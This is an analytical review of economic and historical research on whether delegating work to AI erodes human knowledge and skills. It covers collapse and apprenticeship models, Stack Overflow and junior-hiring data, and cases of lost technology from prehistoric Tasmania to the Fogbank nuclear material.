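Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator deliberately limit the precision of the advice by adding random noise to it. If general knowledge has already fallen below the tipping point, the regulator first blocks the advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and general knowledge recovers. It then allows advice up to the precision that maximises long-run welfare. A community that still has plenty of general knowledge can skip the complete block.

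The calculation behind this averages over an endless future, so a moratorium of any finite length does not lower the average, even though the people living through it would be considerably worse off. In the worked example, withdrawing the advice from cohort 4 would cut its success rate from 40.6% to 32.9%. If the guesses were medical diagnoses, more of that cohort's patients would be misdiagnosed for the sake of later patients.

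Kallel and El Louadi doubt that anyone could carry the policy out, because no developer wants to make its product worse, accuracy is hard to define, and a country that limited its own AI would fall behind others. They accept that individual professions could set limits, as some already do on the form of advice. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, adds that firms earn money from personalised predictions but very little from checking and sharing what everyone needs to know, and that the United States in particular would lose economic and strategic advantages by changing this.

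Strengthening pooling is a better option within the model, since it raises welfare whatever the elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi recommend it for that reason, and suggest supporting universities, professional bodies and open repositories. But the returns diminish, because in large communities the complete-collapse threshold rises only with the logarithm of I. With α = 1.2, a tenfold increase in pooling eventually raises the tolerable AI precision by less than one unit.

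### The people in the model

Everyone in the model is the same age, has the same motives and lives for one period. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that real communities contain older experts who teach and check others' work because they care about their successors or their reputation. They have no reason to stop when an AI solves other people's everyday problems. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in human evolution helped keep children alive long after having their own. Adding even a few such people to the model has the same mathematical effect as synthetic data, and knowledge can no longer stay at zero.

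Robbins is right about this, but a community's general knowledge can stay above zero and still be very low. Suppose older experts in the worked example add 0.1 to X each period, about 2% of what everyone added together without AI. General knowledge then settles at about 0.41 instead of 1.52. Never-skilling would also leave nobody to replace the experts when they die. Robbins mentions a model by the economist Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level tasks disrupts the transfer of skill from experts to novices.

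The assumption about motives matters even more, because collapse to zero requires the elasticity of effort with respect to its reward to be above 4. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate this elasticity, and they acknowledge that compulsory training, as in medicine, makes effort less elastic. Kallel and El Louadi expect the elasticity to vary widely, since doctors, lawyers and engineers also learn because of licensing, liability and pride in their work. They propose measuring it by comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times. However, they define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, so their estimate would not directly show whether the response of effort to its reward is above 4.

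More broadly, Kallel and El Louadi argue that the model counts only losses because it cannot represent new skills that AI might make valuable, such as judging machine output. They also argue that people expected writing, printing and the internet to ruin the mind, yet general knowledge grew. They concede that, unlike these technologies, AI replaces the reasoning itself, which weakens the comparison considerably.

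The model assumes that people still make the decisions, which is its most important assumption for a society that delegates its technical work completely. Losing general knowledge hurts people in the model because they can no longer make sense of the advice. If a machine both diagnosed and treated the patient, nobody would need to understand its advice, and success rates could stay high while X went to zero. People would lose their knowledge without the falling success rates that might have warned them. The model's conclusion about welfare would no longer apply, but its conclusion about effort still would, since people would have even less reason to learn.

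### Evidence from Stack Overflow

The best data on whether people have stopped adding to a common stock of knowledge come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly ask and answer each other's questions. Posting was already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, from about 110,000 posts a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. Six months after ChatGPT's release, it was down to 40,000. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from the earlier decline, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had difficulty accessing ChatGPT. It also uses two mathematics sites for comparison, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Relative to these sites, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% after six months.

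The decline went much further. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.3 million questions about 30 programming languages and found that three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions was about 80% below its earlier trend. Stack Overflow's total for July 2026 was 99.3% below its March 2014 peak, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

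Both studies found larger falls in the more popular programming languages. This fits the model, because AI has more training data for these languages and gives better advice about them. But AI does not fully explain the decline of such sites. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) covers a smaller sister site for programmers who work with the Ethereum blockchain, where questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. The site had been losing its experts for other reasons before AI assistants arrived. Its highest-rated users wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and 10.9% in 2022.

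The loss would hardly matter if only trivial questions had disappeared. Han and colleagues found that the share of advanced questions in a sample about the language Python rose from 15% to 53.8%, while basic ones almost vanished, and they conclude that more complex knowledge persists. But the number of advanced questions may still have fallen. If Python questions also fell by 80%, there were about 11 advanced questions after ChatGPT for every 15 before. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had found early on that experienced users cut back too, and that the votes posts received hardly changed, which suggests that people were not giving up only the worst posts. However, Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that Sharma and Li found a 3.9% rise in questions that combined topics in new ways after ChatGPT's release. Their data end in 2023, before most of the fall.

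This is good evidence that people stop sharing knowledge in public when a machine can answer them in private, but much weaker evidence for the rest of the model. A programmer who asks an AI may learn as much as one who asks a stranger, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that some of the reasoning may have moved to private chats and company documents. The old answers are still online. People also use Stack Overflow to pool knowledge, so its decline might mean that they share less, not that they put less effort into learning. Nobody can calculate the elasticity of effort from question counts, because these don't measure how much the reward for learning has changed.

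Kallel and El Louadi also expect AI advice itself to get worse once people stop replenishing the knowledge it draws on. They call this the model's most distinctive prediction, but it comes from their own simplified version. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the AI's precision stays fixed however little people know. AI does deteriorate in other models. In Baumann and Akçay's *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), it loses accuracy and variety by training on its own output. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) predicts that workers displaced by AI would partly return as its data got worse, which would slow the loss of human skill. There is no sign of this in programming so far. Questions on Stack Overflow have almost stopped, yet over the same period AI has gone from answering simple coding questions to writing most of the code at the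 leading AI companies.

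## Models of lost apprenticeship and unused skill

The knowledge-collapse model leaves out tacit knowledge, teachers and forgetting. Economists have built other models of what happens when machines take over apprentices' work, and a group of engineers has modelled people who stop using a skill.

### Who learns from whom

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026), the economist Enrique Ide describes an economy in which everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Ide calls this an overlapping-generations model because the novices of one generation work alongside the experts of the one before. Novices start out the same, with no savings, whereas experts differ in skill. Machines do some of each expert's routine tasks, and novices do the rest. A novice absorbs the tacit knowledge of the expert they work for and has exactly that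 expert's skill in the next period.

Novices all want to work for the best experts and would pay for the chance, but they have no money and cannot borrow, since a lender can't repossess tacit knowledge if the borrower defaults. They can only offer to work for low wages, and wages cannot go below zero. Some trainee chefs work for nothing, and Ide treats the very long hours of junior bankers as a milder version of the same thing.

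If an expert's work consists of N tasks and machines can do I of them, the expert hires N − I novices. This number has to be above one for knowledge to spread, because then the best experts pass their skill to more than one successor each and the weakest experts drop out. In the long run, output is multiplied in every period by

(N − I)^θ

where θ is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the very best experts are further ahead of the rest.

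Now suppose machines become able to do an extra amount of work, Δ, that novices used to do. After t periods, output with the new automation divided by output without it is

(m/h)^Δ · (1 − Δ/(N − I))^−(1−θ) · (1 − Δ/(N − I))^(θt)

Here m is the productivity of machines and h is that of novices. The first factor is the gain from using machines that do the tasks better. The second is the gain from weaker experts starting to produce, because top experts now need fewer novices and some novices go to weaker experts who previously had none. The last factor is the loss. It starts at 1 and shrinks every period, because the novices who moved learn from weaker experts and later teach what they learned.

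In Ide's illustration, N is 2.7, I is 1, Δ is 0.5, θ is 0.5, and machines are twice as productive as novices. Output immediately rises by 68%. The economy is still 41% ahead after one period and 19% ahead after two, but it has lost the gain after three, and after four it is 16% behind and falling further back. Ide discounts each period as ten years at about 4% a year, which would put the reversal about thirty years after the automation. The combined discounted income of all generations falls by more than 17%, even if the machines cost nothing.

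No novice loses a job in this example, but the best 83% of experts now train all the novices, where the best 59% did before. A government that tracked only the number of entry-level jobs would not detect the change. The market doesn't correct the problem because the best experts gain from automating, and the novices who lose places with them have no money to pay for keeping those places open.

Technology can also have the opposite effect. If it creates new tasks that only people can do, top experts hire more novices and good practice spreads faster. Automation itself can help if it saves experts so much time that they take on more projects. An architect who can supervise three buildings instead of one may train more people in total, even if each building needs fewer.

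Ide's main result is about slower progress, not loss. Skill keeps improving as long as experts take on more than one novice each. If they take on fewer than one each on average, some novices find no place and learn nothing, and the number of experts shrinks. If each expert trained only half a novice on average, the number of experts would halve every generation and fall to less than a thousandth of its original level after ten generations.

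Some evidence supports the assumption that juniors learn from being near experts. Ide cites research at a large American company in which younger software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. The evidence that AI is moving juniors to worse mentors is much weaker, consisting of press reports that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Nobody has yet tracked where displaced juniors go.

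### Paying for training with routine work

In Ide's example, every novice finds someone to train them. The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo ask when an employer would find it worth training anyone. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano gives the example of a law firm that can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The associate accepts lower pay in exchange for learning the profession. AI can now do much of the contract review, and without the fees from it, the firm would be paying to train people whom its rivals could then hire.

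Before considering AI, Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, worked out how an employer would arrange this bargain to make the most profit. The employer first gives the trainee enough free training to produce 1/e, or about 37%, of what a fully trained person produces. The trainee earns the rest of the knowledge by working. In a 2013 version of the paper, the value of what the trainee knows then grows at the discount rate, the rate at which people mark down future income. The trainee would do better to leave if it grew more slowly, and the employer would lose a cheap worker sooner than necessary if it grew faster.

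A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose the discount rate is 10%, a fully trained person produces $100,000 a year, and the employer keeps everything the trainee produces. The trainee's output grows by 10% a year and the employer discounts it by 10% a year, so every year of training is worth as much today as the first. If the trainee starts at $20,000, training lasts 16.1 years and is worth $322,000 to the employer. A trainee who starts at $60,000 produces more each year but finishes in 5.1 years, so the training is worth $306,000. The most profitable starting output is $100,000 divided by e, or $36,800. Training then lasts ten years and is worth $368,000.

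AI changes this calculation in two ways, which Rayo described in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) as raising the floor and raising the ceiling. The floor rises because a trainee who knows less than the AI produces nothing the employer needs. The ceiling rises if AI makes fully trained people more productive. The latest version of Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* (2025) compares the two using the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. An earlier version used the output of AI working alone as the denominator.

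Garicano and Rayo prove that training is at least as profitable as it was before AI if this ratio is above e. The table extends the simplified calculation to three cases with AI.

| Case | Graduate's yearly output | Output of a novice who just beats AI | Ratio | Length of training | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100,000 | – | – | 10 years | $368,000 |
| AI mainly helps experts | $200,000 | $50,000 | 4 | 10 years | $736,000 |
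| AI mainly replaces beginners | $120,000 | $80,000 | 1.5 | 4.1 years | $324,000 |
| AI improves further | $120,000 | $110,000 | 1.09 | 0.9 years | $96,000 |

With a ratio of 4, the employer would like the trainee to start at $200,000 divided by e, or $73,600. This is above the $50,000 floor, so AI has replaced only work the trainee would not have done anyway. Training lasts as long as before, and it is worth more because the graduate produces more.

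With a ratio of 1.5, the best starting point would be about $44,000, but AI already does everything a person at that level could do. The employer therefore has to start the trainee at $80,000, which leaves much less to teach in exchange for work, so training is shorter and worth less. If AI then improves until the floor is $110,000, training is worth only $96,000, and an employer who spends more than that to recruit and settle in a trainee would stop training people.

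When the ratio falls below e, training is no longer guaranteed to stay as profitable, but it doesn't always become less profitable. If AI raised the graduate's output to $150,000 and the floor to $75,000, for example, the ratio would be only 2, yet training would be worth about $520,000.

The ratio falls to 1 when machines match fully trained people, and the trainee's work is then worth nothing. Employers would have no commercial reason to train anyone, which makes this the most important case for a society that delegates all its technical work. Rayo expects that human knowledge would start to disappear if machines matched trained people across the whole workforce. But the model covers only training given in exchange for the trainee's work. Governments, universities and armies also train people, and could continue to do so at a loss if they thought it important.

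### What has happened to junior jobs

The most detailed data on junior jobs come from ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. By then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Since November 2022, it had fallen by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it is still widening. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

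This broadly fits Garicano and Rayo's model. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mainly use it to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising. However, nobody has measured the expertise leverage ratio in these occupations, so the data do not show whether e is the right threshold. They are an even weaker test of Ide's model because they do not record who trains whom.

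AI may also not be the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive. Some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they take education into account, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

An October 2026 study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris found a similar pattern in hiring. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*, permanent hiring of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28.3% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Among young software developers and engineers, it fell by 42%.

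But Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that young people also left permanent jobs less often, with departures falling by 23% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 6% in the least exposed. If fewer people leave, employers have fewer places to fill, so the number of young people at work, and perhaps learning, has probably fallen much less than hiring has. Companies that use AI heavily hired fewer young people than others, without a statistically significant fall in total employment. The researchers measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the gap in hiring had appeared, so they could not establish that AI caused the gap.

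The evidence from Canada is less clear. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* reports that employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. Growth was generally weaker for people under 30 than for those aged 30 to 49, but it was also weaker for people without a bachelor's degree, which is harder to attribute to AI because AI mostly affects office work.

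Even if AI caused all of the American gap, that would not show that anyone had lost technical knowledge. A fall of 19% leaves most beginners in place, and a much smaller number could preserve a skill. Many of the affected jobs are also in fields such as translation, journalism and banking, while nurses and skilled manual workers are among the least exposed. Software is the main exception, since vital systems depend on it. Employment figures also do not measure what people know. A junior programmer may keep a job but learn very little by leaving all the work to AI, or move to a small firm and learn a lot.

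Beginners might also learn without a junior job. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that AI could create personalised simulations that teach far more efficiently than ordinary work experience, and that trainees would pay to practise instead of earning while they learn. Simulations might make up for a shortage of junior jobs, but trainees who couldn't afford them would need somebody else to pay. A simulation also can't teach tacit knowledge that neither the AI nor its makers have.

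The experts who could train the next generation will be working for decades. Antonin Bergeaud, one of the economists behind the French study, warned in Clubic's *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* that when companies stop recruiting for several years, they stop training people in some skills, young people choose other fields, and a shortage follows. Normally a shortage would raise experts' pay and give companies a reason to train again. But if AI could do the experts' work by then, companies might not notice the shortage, and hiring might never recover. Three and a half years of hiring data are not enough to tell which will happen.

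### Skills that people stop using

Some people will keep their jobs but hand most of the work to AI. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model what happens to their skills. The three are electrical engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, and they use two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is human capability, on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 1 (full competence). D is the share of tasks people delegate, and K is AI capability on the same scale as H.

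In the first equation, skill grows through learning and shrinks through forgetting. People learn at a rate α, but only from the share of tasks, 1 − D, that they still do themselves. They learn faster if they already have some skill, and more slowly as they approach full competence. A small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning. People forget at a rate β, in proportion to how much they delegate.

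In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are, and γ controls how strongly they respond to the difference. They also copy other people. D̄ is the average level of delegation, and δ is the strength of the social pressure. While K is below 1, the system has two stable outcomes: people keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or they lose all of it and delegate everything.

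Park and colleagues estimated β, the rate at which skill decays, from earlier studies. In one, doctors who had worked with AI found fewer growths in colonoscopies, with detection down 21% after 12 weeks. To fit that decline, Park and colleagues left out learning and assumed that skill decays exponentially. With β at 0.02 a week, the share of skill that remains after 12 weeks is e^(−0.02 × 12) = e^(−0.24) = 0.787, a 21% decline.

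The arithmetic is right, but Park and colleagues calculated β from the same 21%, so the model was almost certain to match it. A model in which skill fell by a fifth and stayed there would fit just as well. They also fitted the model to students, people who navigate by GPS, and airline pilots, using one data point for each group, and they accept that such fits have no degrees of freedom. Some of the data also do not measure forgetting. The students scored 17% lower than others who had studied without AI, which suggests that they had learned less. For the pilots, Park and colleagues treat a 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% loss of skill.

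### The threshold and the case for compulsory practice

*The enrichment paradox* claims that human capability collapses suddenly once K passes about 0.85. Park and colleagues found this by simulating 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.594 at a K of 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90, and 0.045 at 0.95. They estimate K for real AI systems by comparing the systems' exam and coding scores with those of human experts, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 two years later. If they were right, AI would have passed the threshold years ago.

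However, the threshold depends heavily on where people start. Everyone in the simulation starts with a capability of about 0.8 and initially delegates about 10% of tasks. Park and colleagues set γ and δ to the same value, so in the second equation delegation grows when K − H + D̄ is positive. If K is 0.9, this is 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.2, and people begin to delegate more. For people who start at 0.95 and delegate 2%, it is 0.9 − 0.95 + 0.02 = −0.03, so they delegate less and keep their skill. Skilled people who delegate little could therefore keep their skill even when K is well above 0.85. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis generated by the model and say that nobody has observed it.

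They also claim that modest amounts of compulsory practice would preserve most human capability. With K at 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised average capability by 92%, from 0.159 to 0.305, which is still less than a third of full competence. Capability passed one half only when people did 40% of tasks themselves. In another simulation, making the AI unavailable a quarter of the time had a similar effect, raising capability from 0.127 to 0.346. Practice helps in the model, but the simulations do not support the idea that one day a week without AI would be enough to preserve most capability.

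The largest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds' skills. With only three parameters, the model closely fits 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. But it measures delegation by internet adoption, and pupils with internet access do not necessarily hand their mathematics to a machine. Nearly all the data also predate ChatGPT. Scores fell in Finland and Sweden, where many people were online early, and rose a little in Indonesia and Turkey. Anything else that changed more in Finland and Sweden than in Indonesia and Turkey could explain this pattern equally well, and Park and colleagues accept that their analysis does not establish a cause.

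The model is least convincing where AI is most capable. Once K reaches 1, the skilled outcome is no longer stable, and the model predicts that people will eventually lose any skill at which machines match them. Chess players are a clear counterexample. The model leaves out reasons people keep up a skill, such as enjoyment, competition and legal requirements. Park and colleagues say calculators are harmless because the "scope" of what they do is narrow, but neither equation includes scope.

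Their own equation also gives a much faster recovery than they claim. They conclude that a society which delegated for ten years would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, and that people with no skill would take about 2,000 time units to reach half of full competence. Solving the equation with their values of α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01 gives about 92 units. They seem to have applied the very slow initial rate of learning throughout, although learning speeds up as soon as people have a little skill. If a time unit is a month and β is 0.03, their usual value, people who delegated everything for ten years would fall from full competence to about 3%, then return to 90% about nine years after giving up AI. A real society could take much longer, because people in the model can relearn a skill without teachers, records, tools or suppliers.

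## Historical cases of lost technology

Models of lost knowledge rely on assumptions about how fast people forget and how easily they relearn. Researchers can check some of these assumptions against history, because communities have lost techniques before and a few have tried to recover them. The best-studied cases range from prehistoric Tasmania to American shipyards, aircraft factories and weapons plants.

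### Tasmania after the sea rose

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when land still joined it to Australia. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea flooded this land and left a strait 200 kilometres wide, which isolated the islanders for about ten thousand years. When Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century, the islanders' whole toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these, as well as hundreds of specialised tools, including barbed fishing spears, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes.

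The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that Aboriginal Tasmanians had lost some of their technologies because too few people were left to learn from one another. Part of his evidence comes from Rocky Cape, where archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, but only one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools then vanish from the record. Fish had probably supplied about a fifth of the islanders' meat, but fish bones disappear across the island by about 3,800 years ago. Early European visitors caught huge numbers of fish there, and the islanders refused to eat them.

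The islanders also seem to have stopped making warm clothes. They slung wallaby skins over their shoulders and greased their bare skin, while people in southern Australia wrapped themselves in possum-skin cloaks. The two losses may be connected, since people probably made clothing with some of the bone tools.

One archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the islanders may never have fished. Henrich answers that later layers still contain seal bones but no fish bones. But he accepts that the islanders may never have had some of the missing tools.

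### How many learners a skill needs

Henrich models how a single skill, such as making nets, passes from one generation to the next. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most learners end up worse than the person they copied, because watching an expert doesn't reveal everything the expert knows. A few do better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them.

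From one generation to the next, the average level of skill, z, changes by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of learners, and ln N is its natural logarithm. α measures how far the most common result falls below the skill of the person copied, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn. β measures how much learners' results vary. The constant 0.577 comes from the lopsided bell curve Henrich uses to describe those results.

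In the formula, the best of N people is, on average, β ln N more skilled than the average person. Learners who copy the best person end up, on average, α − 0.577β less skilled than that person. Average skill therefore rises from one generation to the next if β ln N is larger than α − 0.577β and falls if it is smaller, even though everybody learns from the best teacher available.

Setting Δz to zero gives the number of learners at which a skill just holds steady:

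N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

For a skill with α/β = 7, the threshold N* is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. Average skill rises by about 1.2β per generation with 2,000 learners and falls by about 1.1β with 200. The table shows how quickly the threshold rises as skills get harder.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed | Change per generation with 200 learners | Change per generation with 2,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
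| 5 | 83 | +0.9β | +3.2β |
| 6 | 227 | −0.1β | +2.2β |
| 7 | 616 | −1.1β | +1.2β |
| 8 | 1,674 | −2.1β | +0.2β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −3.1β | −0.8β |

Henrich estimates that about 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. He leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives about 1,000 learners for each skill, or 800 without the older people who were unlikely to take up anything new. By his formula, 800 learners could maintain skills with a ratio up to about 7.3. Harder skills would decay, while easier ones could keep improving. This would explain why, in the archaeological record, the islanders' stone tools became somewhat finer while their bone tools disappeared.

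Nobody had measured α or β for a real tool, though, and Henrich hoped archaeologists would measure them experimentally. Without those measurements, the formula can explain almost any pattern of loss after the fact, because one can always assume the lost skill was above the threshold.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Some archaeologists think the islanders gave up these technologies for good reasons. Grease may have protected them better than clothing, for example, and seals and seabirds may have been a better source of food than fish. Henrich tests this idea against the hunter-gatherers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. They lived ten degrees further south than the Tasmanians and ate similar animals, yet they fished with lines, spears and nets, hunted with bows, and sewed skins into capes and leggings. A cold, wet climate is therefore unlikely to have made all the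 missing Tasmanian tools useless. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they had stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

The anthropologist Dwight Read, in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), objected to the model itself. He argued that learners could not find and copy the most skilled person on an entire island, and that local groups in Tasmania were isolated from one another. He also gave counterexamples, which *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* summarises as small populations that have maintained highly complex technologies.

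Henrich replied in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006) that his unrealistic assumption, that everyone can find the best teacher, makes loss harder to explain. If a skill decays even then, it will decay faster when people can't find that teacher. He also pointed to signs that Tasmanian groups were in contact. Hunting with dogs spread rapidly across the island, and fine stone from a quarry near the west coast turned up all along the western and northern coasts. Read answered in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* that models of this kind plainly contradict the data on hunter-gatherers.

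Vaesen, Collard and colleagues disputed both the model and the evidence in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people learn only from a parent, or copy whatever most people do, a larger population does not become more skilled. Vaesen and colleagues also note that skill depends heavily on practice, so a community could make up for the loss of its best craftspeople by practising more.

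Vaesen and colleagues make a more damaging case against the Tasmanian evidence. Bone points are the only objects the islanders are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Long after giving them up, the islanders still wove baskets and built bark canoes, which are harder to make. If isolation destroyed the most difficult skills first, bone points should have outlasted canoes. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women swam alongside and pulled.

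Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that had tested population size against at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Only two found that size mattered. Four found that complexity went only with environmental risk, roughly the danger of coming home without food. The positive results seem to come from studies of farmers and fishers. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), co-written by Mark Collard, one of the critics, had found that larger groups had richer and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding peoples.

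Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), gave a good answer to the objection about learning from parents. The original model already allowed a fraction p of learners to copy the best person while the rest copied a parent. This multiplies the right-hand side of the formula by p, which slows the change but leaves the threshold where it was. A simulation in which people learn only from parents sets p to zero, so nothing can accumulate. They also argue that what matters is the number of people who share what they know. A census of one village is a poor measure of that number if its people constantly visit their neighbours. But they left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, so their reply does not explain the bone points.

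Laboratory experiments on whether larger groups develop better skills also conflict. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger or better-connected groups became more skilled at an unfamiliar task. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports that paper planes flew further over successive generations of participants when each person could learn from one earlier participant, but not when they could learn from two or four, perhaps because they had too much to remember.

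Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, conclude that population size cannot be the main cause of cultural complexity but may be one of several. They also find a gap in Henrich's argument, which assumes that a skill stays equally difficult as people get worse at it. A badly made net may also be simpler and easier to copy, so the decline could stop at a cruder version that people can still pass on, rather than end in total loss.

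The model is more useful than the Tasmanian case because its N counts the people learning a skill, not the people living in a country. If a nation of a hundred million has 200 people learning to design gas turbines, N for that skill is 200. Even without a fall in population, delegation to machines could therefore shrink N enough for a skill to be lost, as the rising sea may have done in Tasmania. But the highest difficulty ratio that learners can sustain depends only on the logarithm of N, so cutting their number from a million to ten thousand lowers it only from about 14.4 to 9.8. Engineers also have textbooks, measuring instruments and formal training, which reduce the errors that α represents, so a small modern profession could be much less likely to lose its skills than a small group of prehistoric net-makers.

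### Could people uninvent nuclear weapons?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that writing does not completely prevent the loss of technical knowledge. They challenge the common belief that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They accept that physics textbooks would survive disarmament, but weapons designers also rely on tacit knowledge, which would be lost if design stopped and the last designers died without training successors. In their view, a country that wanted the weapons back would then have to go through something like the original invention again.

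The historical evidence in MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) concerns countries that tried to copy an existing weapon. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, Stalin gave the work top priority, and in June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American design. Copying the bomb still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American project.

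These delays are weaker evidence than they seem, because both countries also had to produce the nuclear material, and the Soviet Union had to do so in an economy that the war had devastated. They therefore spent part of the time building an industry as well as learning a craft. The British case is the stronger evidence, because people with first-hand experience still had to solve many practical problems again.

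MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. By then the laboratories had put much of their knowledge into computer programs, some as long as a million lines. The designers insisted that the programs did not replace human judgment. Only a few dozen people in the United States had full design experience, and their number was falling quickly as they retired. The designers had an interest in saying that they could not be replaced, but they were also the only people in a position to know whether it was true.

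The Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore laboratory in the United States ran from 1964 to 1967, suggests that reinvention might be easier than this. The laboratory asked three young physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from public information alone. After about three person-years of work over two and a half years, they had produced a paper design that the laboratory's specialists judged credible.

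The experiment is good evidence that capable people can reconstruct a design without help from earlier designers, as long as general scientific education survives. It is much weaker evidence that they could build the weapon, because the three physicists did not have to produce any material, machine any part or work out why something failed. They also knew from the start that the task was possible, which the original inventors did not. These findings are mostly compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim, since they call uninvention "qualified" and accept that people willing to take short cuts could put together a crude device fairly quickly. A society would take longer to regain the ability to make sophisticated, reliable weapons.

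Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, later revised the argument. In his view, tacit knowledge depends on dealings between the different groups in the weapons complex, such as the designers, the engineers and the factories, as well as on what individual designers know. If so, a country could keep all its designers and still lose the ability to build what they design, because the people who turned drawings into objects had gone. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes a similarly broad view, treating a weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, in which the erosion of tacit knowledge is only one of several things that make disarmament hard to reverse.

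The United States is only a partial test of the argument. It stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 but kept its laboratories open and pays for programmes that preserve weapons expertise. It did lose the ability to make one material.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. A government plant made it until the end of the 1980s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, was planning to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank, but no longer knew how to make it. According to a March 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, this was because the NNSA had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

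The agency had anticipated the difficulty. It planned to build a new production facility early enough to relearn the process, to practise in a small pilot plant in the meantime, and to look for a substitute material. According to the auditors, it did none of these effectively. The new facility was late, which left little time to solve unexpected problems. The auditors attributed $69 million in cost overruns and a delay of at least a year to the handling of Fogbank. The agency finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year later than planned.

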